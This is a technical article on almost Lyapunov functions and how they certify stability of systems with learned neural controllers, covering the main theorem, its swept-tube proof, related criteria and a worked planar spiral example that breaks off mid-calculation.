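# Almost Lyapunov functions for approximately stable and stochastic systems, and their use in certifying learned controllers

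## Lyapunov functions and the ways a stability proof can fall short

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a moving system a number that is zero at a chosen target, is positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system settles at the target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in his 1892 thesis, and control engineers still use it because it works without solving the equations of motion. An *almost* Lyapunov function fails to fall fast enough on some small set of states. It still proves that the system ends up near the target if the size of that set and the dynamics meet certain conditions. Such weaker proofs are useful because a complete proof can be infeasible for learned controllers, which are control rules (usually neural networks) whose parameters engineers fit to data or train by reinforcement learning.

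### Stability and the decrease condition

The system follows a differential equation, ẋ = f(x). The state x is a list of n numbers (for a drone, its position, velocity and tilt), and f gives the rate at which each number changes. The function f already includes the controller. A machine with a control input u obeys ẋ = F(x, u), and a controller computes the input from the state by a rule u = k(x). Substituting this rule gives the closed loop, f(x) = F(x, k(x)).

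An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system placed there stays there. By convention, the target is an equilibrium at the origin. It is stable if trajectories stay as close to it as desired whenever they start close enough, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Exponential stability also guarantees a rate of convergence. Yao, in *Lyapunov Stability*, requires |x(t)| ≤ M e^(−αt) |x(0)| for all starts within some distance of the origin, where M is finite and the rate α is positive. An M above 1 allows the state to move away from the origin before converging. The target's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it.

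Proving any of this with a function V requires the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. By the chain rule, this rate is V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x), the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity of the state, and it depends only on the state x. The decrease condition is that, for some positive number a, V̇(x) < −aV(x) at every state x other than the target.

The simplest example is ẋ = −x with V = x². Then V̇ = 2x·(−x) = −2x² = −2V, so the condition holds for every a below 2. Solving V̇ = −2V gives V(t) = V(0)e^(−2t), and taking square roots gives |x(t)| = |x(0)|e^(−t), which is exponential convergence with M = 1 and α = 1. The same reasoning works when the equation can't be solved explicitly. If V̇ < −aV, then e^(at)V(x(t)) has a negative derivative and never exceeds its starting value, so V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−at). MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* derives exponential stability from this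 inequality. If V also lies between k₀|x|² and k₁|x|² for positive constants k₀ and k₁, the distance to the target shrinks at rate a/2, with M = √(k₁/k₀).

If a were 3 in this example, the condition would fail at every state, even though V decreases everywhere and every trajectory converges. A failure of the decrease condition may therefore mean only that V decreases more slowly than the chosen a requires.

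Most systems satisfy the decrease condition only in part of the state space. The proof then uses sublevel sets, the sets of states where V is at most some value c. If V falls everywhere on the boundary of a sublevel set, trajectories can cross that boundary only inward. If the decrease condition holds throughout a bounded sublevel set, apart from the target, every trajectory that starts there converges to the target, so the set lies inside the region of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³, again with V = x², V̇ = −2(1 − x²)V, and the condition with a = 1 holds for x² < 1/2. The proof therefore covers initial states with |x| below about 0.71, while the true region of attraction is |x| < 1. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) notes that checking the decrease in an arbitrarily thin band around a sublevel set is enough to show that trajectories never leave it, though not that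 they converge.

All of these proofs also use Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant L of a function g bounds how fast g can change, meaning that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y in the region. With this bound, checking one state also covers the states near it. If V̇ + aV equals −m at some state, with m positive, and L is a Lipschitz constant of V̇ + aV, then the decrease condition holds at every state in the region less than m/L away from it.

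### Why a neural controller makes the condition hard to check

The decrease condition must hold at infinitely many states, so it can be hard to verify even without neural networks. When f and V are polynomials of high degree, V̇ is also a polynomial, and Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2020) point out in *Almost Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems* that deciding whether it is negative everywhere away from the origin is computationally hard. Standard techniques may then confirm the inequality on part of the region and leave the rest undecided.

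With a neural controller, f contains a function with thousands of parameters, and V is often a second network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which enforces the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states during training and then verifies them over a continuous region. Verification is the computationally demanding step. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) study networks V built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into polyhedral pieces, and its graph over each piece is flat. They classify the verification problem as co-NP-complete. A single state where the condition fails can be checked quickly and proves that V is not a Lyapunov function, but no known method can always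 confirm the absence of such states in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Their example is the two-dimensional system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate network with eight neurons divides the square [−10, 10]² into sixteen pieces, and the verifier finds violations in ten of them. The trajectories still converge to the origin, so the fault lies in the candidate rather than the system. The violating states are added to the training data for the next attempt.

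Although verification is hard in the worst case, it can still succeed on particular systems, and Yarbrough and colleagues report certifying some that earlier verifiers could not handle. High dimension is more difficult to overcome. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Branch-and-bound verifiers, which split the region into boxes and keep splitting those they cannot settle, are more efficient than a grid. But the computation they need also grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that formal verification can eventually become intractable.

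A proof can also fall short near the origin, where V, V̇ and the margin m all shrink to zero and rounding error eventually exceeds the margin. In practice, verifiers exclude a small region around the origin; Yarbrough and colleagues omit states whose coordinates are all smaller than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. Such a check proves only that trajectories reach a small sublevel set around the excluded region. Proving convergence to the origin requires a separate local argument.

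### Four weaker situations

An engineer who cannot establish the full decrease condition may still have something close to it. Four such situations could all be described as "V nearly always decreases", but they differ in what is uncertain and in what one can conclude.

The condition may fail on a small set of states. Let D be the region of interest, excluding a neighbourhood of the origin, and let Ω be the bad set, the states in D where V̇(x) ≥ −aV(x). In Ω, V may rise or merely fall too slowly. Ω has small volume, but its shape and position may be unknown. Under further conditions, every trajectory that starts in a region slightly smaller than D still reaches a small neighbourhood of the origin and stays there. Liu and colleagues describe two situations in which there may be a bad set. A perturbation of the dynamics can spoil a V that worked for the original system, or the sign of V̇ can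 be impractical to determine everywhere.

Trajectories can fail to converge to the origin even when the region where the Lyapunov function does not decrease has small volume. Suppose we alter ẋ = −x so that the state moves outward on a tiny interval around x = 1. Since f is continuous, it must be zero at the outer edge of that interval, so a trajectory starting at x = 2 converges to that point, however short the interval is. The almost Lyapunov theorem excludes this case by requiring a non-vanishing vector field, meaning one whose magnitude stays above some positive number throughout D.

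A different weakening keeps the inequality at every state but adds a bounded error ε, giving V̇ ≤ −aV + ε. The size of the error at each moment is unknown, but its limit is known. The result is practical stability, which means convergence to a neighbourhood whose size depends on that limit. If an unknown disturbance d, never larger than δ in magnitude, acts on the example, then ẋ = −x + d and V̇ = −2x² + 2xd ≤ −V + δ², so V must fall whenever |x| exceeds δ. V can therefore rise only near the target, whereas a bad set of small volume may lie anywhere in the region, and a trajectory may have to pass through it to reach the target.

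In a noisy system, V may decrease only in expectation. Suppose each step multiplies x by 1.2 or 0.2 with equal probability. From every state, V = x² has an even chance of rising by 44 per cent, but its expected next value is (1.44 + 0.04)/2 = 0.74 times its present value. The path of any single run is uncertain even when the dynamics are known perfectly, so the conclusions are about probabilities or averages over runs. Proofs of this kind use supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value is at most their present value.

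Finally, someone may have checked the condition only at sampled states. The condition may in fact hold everywhere, but random samples alone can't establish this. They give only a bound on the violation rate, which is the probability that a newly drawn state lies in the bad set, and a confidence that the bound is correct. The randomness comes from drawing the samples, and the dynamics may be entirely deterministic, whereas in a noisy system randomness acts on the trajectory itself. Inferring where trajectories go from a low violation rate requires a further theorem. Liu and colleagues propose combining the two steps by using random samples to bound the relative volume of the bad set, then treating V as an almost Lyapunov function.

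An almost Lyapunov function is a function V that decreases along solutions except on a small set. *On almost Lyapunov functions* (Liberzon, Ying and Zharnitsky, 2014) introduced the term for deterministic systems and assumed only an upper bound on the volume of the set where V fails to decrease. Control theorists already had other ways to handle a V that sometimes rises. One uses higher derivatives of V, which are harder to compute, and amounts to using an ordinary Lyapunov function of a special form. Another compares V at the two ends of a finite time interval, which requires tracing the solutions. The almost Lyapunov approach needs only bounds on f and V over the region.

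### Almost Lyapunov functions and almost global stability

The word "almost" has an older, different meaning in stability theory. An equilibrium is almost globally stable if it is stable and the system converges to it from all starting states except a set of zero volume. For an almost Lyapunov function, the exceptions are instead the states where V does not satisfy the decrease condition, and trajectories may pass through this bad set and still converge.

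Rantzer (2001), in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, gave a test for convergence from almost all initial states. The test replaces V with a density function ρ that is non-negative and smooth away from the origin. If the divergence ∇·(ρf) is positive at almost every state, and ρf/|x| has a finite integral over the states with |x| ≥ 1, then almost every trajectory tends to the origin. Rantzer interprets ρ as the density of a substance that is produced at every point and flows along the trajectories. If this density settles to a finite value everywhere except at the origin, almost all of the substance must flow to the origin.

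One of his examples shows how far apart the two notions lie:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂², ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

With ρ = |x|⁻⁴ the divergence is 4|x|⁻⁴, which is positive, so almost all trajectories converge to the origin. The exceptions start on the half-line x₂ = 0, x₁ ≥ 2, where x₁ = 2 is a second equilibrium and the state goes to infinity from any point beyond it. For V = |x|² on the same system, V̇ = 2(x₁ − 2)V, so V rises on the whole half-plane x₁ > 2. V therefore rises on a set of infinite area, even though the starting points that fail to converge form a set of zero area.

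A pendulum with friction is the standard physical example. It comes to hang straight down from almost every start, but a one-dimensional set of starts leads to the upright position instead, as Angeli and Praly (2011) explain in *Stability Robustness in the Presence of Exponentially Unstable Isolated Equilibria*. They build an energy-like function that strictly decreases everywhere except at the two equilibria, and use it to show that sufficiently small disturbances still leave almost every trajectory near the hanging position. An almost Lyapunov argument could not cover a region that contains the upright position. That state is in the bad set because V is positive and V̇ is zero there, and the system's speed is also zero, which violates the non-vanishing condition.

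## The almost Lyapunov theorem and its proof

V can rise only while a trajectory is inside the bad set, so Liu and colleagues use the set's volume to bound how long the trajectory can stay there. A trajectory that stays above some minimum speed and cannot turn too sharply must keep reaching new states, so it soon has to leave a small set. Their theorem gives conditions under which V is lower when the trajectory leaves the worst part of the bad set than when it entered.

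### Hypotheses and conclusion

The system is again ẋ = f(x), with n state variables and the target at the origin. Both f and the gradient of V must be locally Lipschitz. V therefore cannot be a ReLU network, because the gradient of such a network jumps between linear pieces. The controller can still be a ReLU network, because f itself only has to be locally Lipschitz.

The region of interest is a band between two levels of V,

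D = {x : c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂}, with 0 < c₁ < c₂,

and it must be closed and bounded. For a chosen rate a > 0, the bad set is again Ω = {x ∈ D : V̇(x) ≥ −aV(x)}. Two further hypotheses concern the dynamics:

- f(x) ≠ 0 at every state of D (the non-vanishing condition);
- b < ac₁, where b is the largest value of V̇ on D.

Under these hypotheses there are positive constants ε̄, g and h with the following property. Suppose that every connected component of Ω has volume at most ε, for some ε below ε̄. Then there is a time T such that every trajectory starting in D with V(x(0)) < c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε satisfies

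V(x(t)) ≤ c₂ for all t ≥ 0, and

V(x(t)) ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε for all t ≥ T.

In words, a trajectory that starts slightly inside the outer boundary never crosses it. It enters a slightly enlarged inner sublevel set by a time T that is the same for all such trajectories, and it stays there. The margin gε allows for a temporary rise in V. The margin hε^(1/n) keeps the trajectory far enough from the edges of D for the volume argument to work. This second margin shrinks slowly with ε in high dimensions. In six dimensions, making ε a million times smaller makes the margin only ten times smaller.

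The volume limit applies to each component of Ω separately, so the total volume of the bad set may be much larger than ε̄ if it consists of separate small patches.

The theorem does not guarantee that V falls steadily or that trajectories converge to the origin. It assumes nothing about the dynamics where V < c₁, so another equilibrium or a periodic orbit may exist there. Even when the bad set is empty, the theorem guarantees only that trajectories come down to the level c₁. If the ordinary decrease condition holds at every state with V ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/n) except the origin, the two results together prove convergence to the origin. The theorem guarantees nothing for trajectories that start in the thin outer rim of D. The margins must also fit inside the band, which means c₁ + 2hε^(1/n) + gε < c₂. This needs a separate check because ε < ε̄ does not ensure it.

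The constants depend on a few properties of f and V over D.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L₀ and L̄₀ | minimum and maximum speed (length of f) |
| L₁ | Lipschitz constant of f |
| M₁ | maximum length of the gradient of V |
| M₂ | Lipschitz constant of the gradient of V |
| α = M₁L₁ + M₂L̄₀ | Lipschitz constant of V̇ |
| χₙ | volume of the ball of radius 1 in n dimensions |

The formula for α follows from V̇ = ∇V·f. Over a unit of distance, the change in f alters V̇ by at most M₁L₁, and the change in the gradient alters it by at most M₂L̄₀. The proof still works with a lower bound in place of L₀ and upper bounds in place of the other constants and b, although looser bounds give a smaller ε̄.

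### A tube of bad states around the trajectory

The proof begins by separating the worst bad states from the rest. For a number η between 0 and 1, let

Ω_η = {x ∈ D : V̇(x) ≥ −ηaV(x)}.

With η = 1 this is the whole bad set Ω, and with η = 0 it contains only the states where V fails to fall. The proof fixes an η strictly between these extremes and follows the trajectory through Ω_η. Around every state of Ω_η there is a ball of states that are at least mildly bad. Its radius is

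γ_η = (1 − η)ac₁ / (α + ηaM₁).

To see this, take x in Ω_η and another state y of D within distance γ_η of it. Between x and y, V̇ changes by at most αγ_η and V by at most M₁γ_η. Hence

V̇(y) ≥ −ηaV(x) − αγ_η ≥ −ηaV(y) − (α + ηaM₁)γ_η = −ηaV(y) − (1 − η)ac₁ ≥ −aV(y),

so y lies in Ω. The last inequality uses V(y) ≥ c₁, and this is one reason why D has to exclude a neighbourhood of the origin. As c₁ goes to zero, the guaranteed radius does too.

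Near the edge of D the ball might stick out of the region, where the bounds no longer hold. The margin hε^(1/n) prevents this. Let r be the radius of a ball of volume ε, so that r = (ε/χₙ)^(1/n). With

h = M₁ / χₙ^(1/n),

the margin hε^(1/n) equals M₁r, the most that V can change over a distance r. Let D* be the band D with a strip of this height in V removed at each edge. A ball of radius r around any state of D* then stays inside D. If γ_η were so large that the ball around some state of Ω_η in D* reached beyond D, a single component of Ω would contain more than a ball of volume ε, contrary to assumption. The ball of radius γ_η therefore lies inside D, and hence inside Ω.

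So when ε is smaller than the volume of a ball of radius γ_η, no state of Ω_η lies in D*. The Lipschitz constants are then enough to prove that V falls everywhere in D*, and the theorem adds little. Setting η = 0 shows that a bad component containing a state in D* where V does not fall must also contain a ball of radius ac₁/α. An application is non-trivial, meaning that V rises somewhere, only if ε̄ is larger than the volume of that ball.

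Consider a stretch of trajectory inside Ω_η. At each moment, draw the disk of radius γ_η centred on the state and perpendicular to its velocity (in the plane this is a line segment). As the state moves, the disks sweep out a connected tube inside Ω. The tube therefore lies in one component of Ω and has volume at most ε.

### Curvature limits the time in the bad set

Let A = χₙ₋₁γ_η^(n−1) be the size of the tube's cross-section, which is 2γ_η in the plane and πγ_η² in three dimensions. If no two disks meet, the tube's volume is A times the length of the path. A crossing of Ω_η that lasts a time τ has length at least L₀τ, so AL₀τ ≤ ε. With

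g = b / (L₀A),

this becomes τ ≤ gε/b. Since V rises at a rate of at most b, no single crossing can raise it by more than gε.

The calculation fails if the tube overlaps itself. A state moving in a tiny loop would sweep the same volume repeatedly and could stay in a small bad set forever. The minimum speed L₀ and the Lipschitz constant L₁ of f rule out such loops. The acceleration of the state is at most L₁ times its speed, and the curvature of its path is at most the acceleration divided by the speed squared. The curvature is therefore at most L₁/L₀, so the path never bends more tightly than a circle of radius R = L₀/L₁. Since f is only Lipschitz, the acceleration may not exist at some times, but it exists at almost all times, which is enough.

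Liu and colleagues prove that a tube of radius γ_η around such a path does not overlap itself if γ_η < R and the path is shorter than

2R(π − arcsin(γ_η/R)).

This is the length of the longer arc between two points 2γ_η apart on a circle of radius R. For the proof, suppose that the disks at two moments share a point z. The path between the two moments, of length ℓ, and the two straight segments from its ends to z form a closed curve. By Fenchel's theorem, a closed curve turns through a total angle of at least 2π. This curve turns through a right angle at each end of the path, because the segments lie in disks perpendicular to the path. It turns through π − φ at z, where φ is the angle between the segments, and through at most ℓ/R along the path. These angles must add up to at least 2π, so φ ≤ ℓ/R.

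Schur's comparison theorem gives the opposite inequality. A path that bends no more tightly than a circular arc of the same length has its ends at least as far apart as the arc's. When ℓ is between πR/2 and πR, this distance forces φ to exceed ℓ/R, which is a contradiction. When ℓ is longer but still under the limit, the ends are more than 2γ_η apart, so disks of radius γ_η centered on them cannot meet. When ℓ is shorter than πR/2, every point of the moving disk is still moving away from the starting disk.

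A limit on path length is awkward to check, so the theorem replaces it with a limit on volume:

ε₁ = A · (2L₀/L₁) · (π − arcsin(L₁γ_η/L₀)).

If ε < ε₁, the tube cannot overlap itself. It would first have to reach the length limit, and by then it would have swept a volume of ε₁, which is more than the volume of its component of Ω. A closed path that never bends more tightly than a circle of radius R has length at least 2πR, so for the same reason no periodic orbit can lie inside Ω_η within D*.

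The argument relies on the velocity being a Lipschitz function of the state. An external input that switches abruptly can put corners in the path, so in *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs*, Liu and Liberzon directly assume a bound on the time spent in the bad region.

### From a short stay to a net decrease

The proof shows that V has a net decrease over every complete crossing of Ω_η. Limiting the rise of V to gε per crossing isn't enough, because a trajectory may cross many bad patches and the rises could add up.

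When the trajectory enters Ω_η, V̇ equals −ηaV, which is at most −ηac₁. The same is true when it leaves. In between, V̇ can change at a rate of at most αL̄₀, because α bounds its change per unit of distance and L̄₀ bounds the speed. It also never exceeds b. In the worst case, V̇ starts at −ηac₁, climbs as steeply as it can, perhaps stays at b for a while, and then descends just in time for the exit. The area under this graph bounds the change in V over a crossing of duration τ:

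φ(τ) = ¼αL̄₀τ² − ηac₁τ, if αL̄₀τ < 2(b + ηac₁);

φ(τ) = bτ − (b + ηac₁)²/(αL̄₀), otherwise.

The upper formula covers crossings too short for V̇ to reach b.

Suppose that ηac₁ = 1, b = 0.5 and αL̄₀ = 10, and that a crossing lasts 0.4 time units. In the worst case, V̇ reaches zero after 0.1 time units and V then rises for 0.2, gaining 0.075. But V loses 0.05 before the rise and 0.05 after it, so the crossing still lowers V by 0.025. A crossing that lasted 0.45 time units would leave V unchanged.

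In general, the balance point for long crossings is τ = (b + ηac₁)²/(αL̄₀b). Multiplying this time by AL₀ gives the second volume threshold,

ε₂ = A · L₀(b + ηac₁)² / (αL̄₀b).

If ε < ε₂, every crossing ends before the balance point. The ε̄ of the theorem is the smaller of ε₁ and ε₂.

The condition b < ac₁ allows a choice of η with b < ηac₁, which makes the upper formula for φ negative throughout its range. Without a useful bound on V̇, a net decrease would still follow for crossings shorter than 4ηac₁/(αL̄₀), which is 0.4 in the illustration. But Liu and colleagues studied this less restricted version and report finding no example to which it applies.

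In the plane, the unrestricted version can never cover a V that rises somewhere in D*, because its area limit is too small. The time limit 4ηac₁/(αL̄₀) corresponds to an area limit of at most 8η(1 − η)(ac₁/α)², which never exceeds 2(ac₁/α)². But a bad component in which V fails to fall somewhere in D* contains a disk of radius ac₁/α, so its area is at least π(ac₁/α)². A small b avoids this problem because it makes ε₂ large. If V can rise only slowly, a trajectory can spend longer in the bad set before the gain outweighs the losses.

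The parameter η must be close enough to 1 to satisfy b < ηac₁ and γ_η < L₀/L₁, but as it approaches 1, the radius γ_η shrinks to zero and both volume thresholds shrink with it. Anyone applying the theorem can try several values of η and keep the one that gives the largest ε̄.

### Repeated crossings

A trajectory can cross Ω_η many times. In any bounded period, V can rise during only finitely many of these crossings, because V̇ takes at least ηac₁/(αL̄₀) units of time to climb from its entry value to zero. Each complete crossing lowers V, but that alone does not prove convergence to a lower level, since the successive decreases could keep shrinking.

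The remedy is to express each decrease as a rate. V is at most c₂ at the start of a crossing, so a change of at most φ(τ), which is negative, multiplies V by at most 1 + φ(τ)/c₂. This is the same as exponential decay over the time τ at the rate

k(τ) = −(1/τ) ln(1 + φ(τ)/c₂).

Let λ(ε) be the smallest value of k(τ) over all crossing times up to gε/b. It is positive whenever ε < ε̄. Outside Ω_η, V decays at a rate above ηa, which is faster than λ(ε), so λ(ε) is a valid rate for the whole journey except at its two ends. The trajectory may start in the middle of Ω_η, and it may be in the middle of Ω_η at the moment t of interest. Either incomplete crossing can raise V by at most gε/2, and a single stretch that includes both ends can raise it by at most gε. For trajectories with complete crossings between the ends, the result is

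V(x(t)) ≤ (V(x(0)) + gε/2)e^(−λ(ε)t*) + gε/2,

where t* is at most 2gε/b shorter than t. The bound holds until V first comes down to c₁ + hε^(1/n). Since V can fall only from c₂ to c₁ in the meantime, this happens no later than ln(c₂/c₁)/λ(ε) + 2gε/b, and this number can serve as T.

Below the level c₁ + hε^(1/n), the disks may extend outside D, so the tube argument no longer applies. But a trajectory that climbs back up to that level can be treated as a new one starting there, so it can rise by at most gε more. This gives the final level in the theorem.

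The rate λ(ε) falls as ε grows and would reach zero at ε₂. If the bad patches are only just small enough, the theorem still gives a finite T, but T may be very long.

### A hidden equilibrium

The theorem is false without the non-vanishing condition. The trap that a short interval of outward motion creates on a line has a counterpart in any number of dimensions, and V need not even rise there. Take V = |x|² and a = 1, and choose a state p strictly inside the band D. Define

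f(x) = −x + ψ(x)p, where ψ(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − p|/r),

with r smaller than |p|. At a distance of r or more from p, this is the system ẋ = −x, with V̇ = −2V. The bad set lies inside the ball of radius r around p, so its volume can be as small as desired. V never rises anywhere, so b = 0 and the condition b < ac₁ holds. But f(p) = −p + p = 0, so a state placed at p stays there. A trajectory that starts further out on the ray from the origin through p also converges to p. However small r is, these trajectories never approach the inner sublevel set.

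Almost all other trajectories pass the ball and approach the origin, but the theorem guarantees convergence from every starting state in its range. A finite sample of simulated trajectories would probably not include the exceptional ray.

A state where the system almost stops is nearly as troublesome as an equilibrium. If ψ(x) is multiplied by 0.99, the velocity at p is −0.01p and the non-vanishing condition holds. The theorem may then apply, but only with a very small volume threshold. The tube radius must be less than L₀/L₁, so ε₁ is below 2πχₙ₋₁(L₀/L₁)^n. In the plane, reducing the minimum speed L₀ by a factor of 100 reduces this bound by a factor of 10,000. The size of L₀ therefore matters as well as the absence of equilibria in D.

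The condition also restricts the motion that can accompany a rise in V. Because V̇ = ∇V·f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between a state where V rises and one where it falls. If neither ∇V nor f is zero there, the velocity is perpendicular to the gradient, so the state is moving along a level set of V. Such motion is impossible in one dimension with V = x², so a non-vanishing f that points towards the origin anywhere on one side does so on that whole side of D. V can rise inside a bad patch without trapping trajectories only in two or more dimensions, where motion along level sets, such as rotation, can carry the state through.

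### The versions of 2014 and 2016

The original theorem, which Liberzon and colleagues proved in 2014, has neither the non-vanishing condition nor the bound on b. Its region is the full sublevel set V ≤ c, including the origin, and ε bounds the volume of the entire bad set. If r(ε) is the radius of a ball of volume ε, and ε is below some threshold, then along any trajectory with V(x(0)) < c − 2M₁r(ε), V never rises more than 2M₁r(ε) above its starting value. V eventually reaches a level R̄(ε) and afterwards stays below R̄(ε) + 2M₁r(ε). R̄ is continuous and increasing, with R̄(0) = 0, so as ε goes to 0, the final set shrinks to the origin and the result becomes Lyapunov's classical theorem.

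The proof compares the given trajectory with a neighbour that avoids the bad set. A ball of volume ε cannot fit inside a bad set of smaller volume, so every state has a good state within distance r(ε). V falls along the neighbouring trajectory, but the distance between the two trajectories may grow, at worst exponentially at a rate set by the Lipschitz constant of f. The argument succeeds if V falls far enough before the trajectories move too far apart.

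On paper this is the stronger theorem, since it assumes less and concludes more, but its threshold is very small. The 2014 paper left open whether there is an example in which V rises somewhere and the bad set is still small enough, and Liu and colleagues state that they could not construct one. They also point out that one can sometimes alter a system to give it an unstable equilibrium away from the origin without increasing the Lipschitz constant from which the 2014 threshold is computed. The theorem cannot be true of the altered system, so its threshold must be smaller than any bad set that could contain such an equilibrium. A method needs more than Lipschitz constants and volumes, such as a lower bound on speed, to distinguish a harmless bad patch from one with an equilibrium inside it.

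Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky added the lower bound in *On almost Lyapunov functions for non-vanishing vector fields* (2016). This conference paper replaced the comparison of neighbouring trajectories with the swept-volume argument and contained the first non-trivial example. It also identified the trade-off, expressed above as the dependence of λ on ε, between the convergence rate and the volume of the bad set. The 2020 paper gives the full proof and adds a global theorem. It also shows that the 2014 theorem's threshold is too small to permit any conclusion about the 2020 paper's example.

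### A global version

To prove convergence to the origin itself, Liu and colleagues apply the theorem on a succession of bands. For every c > 0, let D(c) = {x : c ≤ V(x) ≤ 2c}, and write L₀(c) and b(c) for the minimum speed and the maximum of V̇ on that band. They assume that every band is closed and bounded, that f and the gradient of V are Lipschitz over the whole space, and that V(x) ≥ k₀|x|² for some positive k₀. The ratio b(c)/(ac) must stay below some number less than 1 at every scale. Then there are positive constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ such that the following condition is sufficient: for every c > 0, the largest connected component of the bad set within D(c) has a volume below the smallest of

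K₁L₀(c)^n, K₂c^((n−1)/2)L₀(c) and K₃c^(n/2).

The conclusion is global uniform asymptotic stability, which means that the origin is stable, every trajectory converges to it, and the time needed to come within a given distance of the origin depends only on how far away the trajectory starts.

For a starting state x(0), the proof takes the band with c = ⅔V(x(0)), so V starts at 1.5c. The volume limits keep each of the two margins below c/4. V therefore stays below 1.75c and eventually falls below 1.25c, which is five sixths of its starting value. Repeating the argument from each new state reduces V by at least the same factor each time, taking it towards zero.

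If the system's speed is roughly proportional to its distance from the origin, as in a stable linear system, and V is comparable to |x|², then the three limits and the volume of the band are all proportional to |x|^n. A bad patch may therefore occupy up to some fixed fraction of its band at every scale, so the allowed patch size is large far from the origin and shrinks to zero near it. If the speed falls to zero at any state other than the origin, L₀(c) is zero for the bands containing that state, and the theorem gives no conclusion.

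This condition is hard for a numerical certificate to meet because there are infinitely many bands. Checking a single band and adding a separate local argument is usually easier, and that argument can often use a linear approximation of the dynamics at the origin.

### Other tests that allow V to rise

Butz (1969) showed that a plausible test using only the first two derivatives of V is no weaker than Lyapunov's. The test requires V̈ + τV̇ < 0 for some positive τ, which makes e^(τt)V̇ decrease with time. If V̇ were positive at some state, it would have been larger still at earlier times, and following the trajectory far enough back would make V negative, which is impossible. The test therefore forces V not to rise. Conditions that include the third derivative can be weaker than Lyapunov's, and Meigoli and Nikravesh (2012) continued this line of work in *Stability analysis of nonlinear systems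 using higher order derivatives of Lyapunov function*.

Other tests compare V at different times. Ahmadi and Parrilo, in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*, let V increase locally in a discrete-time system as long as it decreases on average every few steps. *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2022) writes the two-step condition as

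τ(V(xₖ₊₂) − V(xₖ)) + (V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ)) < 0, with τ ≥ 0.

For τ = 1, the average of the next two values of V must be below the present one, so the sequence 1, 1.2, 0.5 satisfies the inequality at its first step. Ahmadi and Parrilo show that when the inequality holds, there is a more complicated function that decreases at every step. This function is W(xₖ) = (1 + τ)V(xₖ) + τV(xₖ₊₁), and its change from one step to the next is exactly the left-hand side of the inequality. For continuous time, *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) discusses a version in which V must be lower after a finite interval whose length may vary from state to state.

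Unlike the almost Lyapunov condition, these inequalities must hold at every state in the region. Liu and colleagues observe that some work on higher derivatives implied that V fails to decrease on a small set of states, but did not use the set's smallness. Their own proof establishes a delayed decrease, since V is lower after each complete crossing of Ω_η than before it.

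## How small the bad set must be: a worked example

We can calculate the volume limit ε̄ from the constants of f and V, and it is usually tiny. Liu and colleagues work through a planar example in which V rises at some states but the bad set is small enough for their theorem to apply. Two steps of their printed calculation are wrong, but correcting them does not change the conclusion.

### A spiral with one faulty disc

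The system is

ẋ₁ = −s(x)x₁ + 2x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − s(x)x₂.

The state circles the origin clockwise at 2 radians per unit of time, and s(x) is the rate at which its distance from the origin shrinks. This rate is 1 everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.01 centred at p = (0.8, 0). Inside the disc,

s(x) = 101|x − p| − 0.01,

which falls steadily from 1 at the edge to −0.01 at the centre.

With V = |x|², the rotation does not affect V, so V̇ = −2s(x)V. Outside the disc, s = 1 and V̇ = −2V. V rises only where s is negative, which is within a distance of about 0.0001 from p. This region covers roughly one ten-thousandth of the disc's area. In the rest of the disc, V still falls, but more slowly than outside.

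The region of interest D is the ring 0.7 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, so c₁ = 0.49 and c₂ = 1. Liu and colleagues choose a = 2, which is meant to make the bad set Ω exactly the disc. Strictly, a must be slightly below 2, because the decrease condition requires V̇ < −aV and V̇ equals −2V outside the disc. This makes the bad set a very slightly smaller disc and changes the other figures negligibly.

### From the constants to the threshold

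The speed of the state is |x|√(s² + 4), and the gradient of V is 2x. These give almost all the constants directly.

| Constant | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L̄₀, maximum speed | 1 × √(1² + 2²) | 2.236 |
| L₀, minimum speed | 0.7 × √(0² + 2²) | 1.4 |
| L₁, Lipschitz constant of f | numerical | 90.78 |
| M₁, maximum gradient length | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| M₂, Lipschitz constant of the gradient | from 2x | 2 |
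| α = M₁L₁ + M₂L̄₀ | 2 × 90.78 + 2 × 2.236 | 186 |
| b, maximum of V̇ | 2 × 0.01 × 0.8² | 0.0128 |
| ac₁ | 2 × 0.49 | 0.98 |

The values of L₀ and L₁ are both conservative. The value L₀ = 1.4 comes from setting s = 0 at a distance of 0.7 from the origin, but s is zero only close to p, and the true minimum speed is 0.7√5, or about 1.57. Since s changes by at most 101 per unit of distance and the disc lies within 0.81 of the origin, L₁ is at most 101 × 0.81 + √5, or about 84.

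The condition b < ac₁ holds easily. With η = 0.6, ηac₁ is 0.588, also well above b, and the radius of the tube around the trajectory is

γ_η = 0.4 × 0.98 / (186 + 0.6 × 2 × 2) ≈ 0.0021.

This is below L₀/L₁ ≈ 0.0154, as the proof requires. In the plane the tube's cross-section A is 2γ_η, about 0.00416, and the formulas for the two volume thresholds give

ε₁ = 0.00416 × 0.03084 × (π − 0.1353) ≈ 3.86 × 10⁻⁴,

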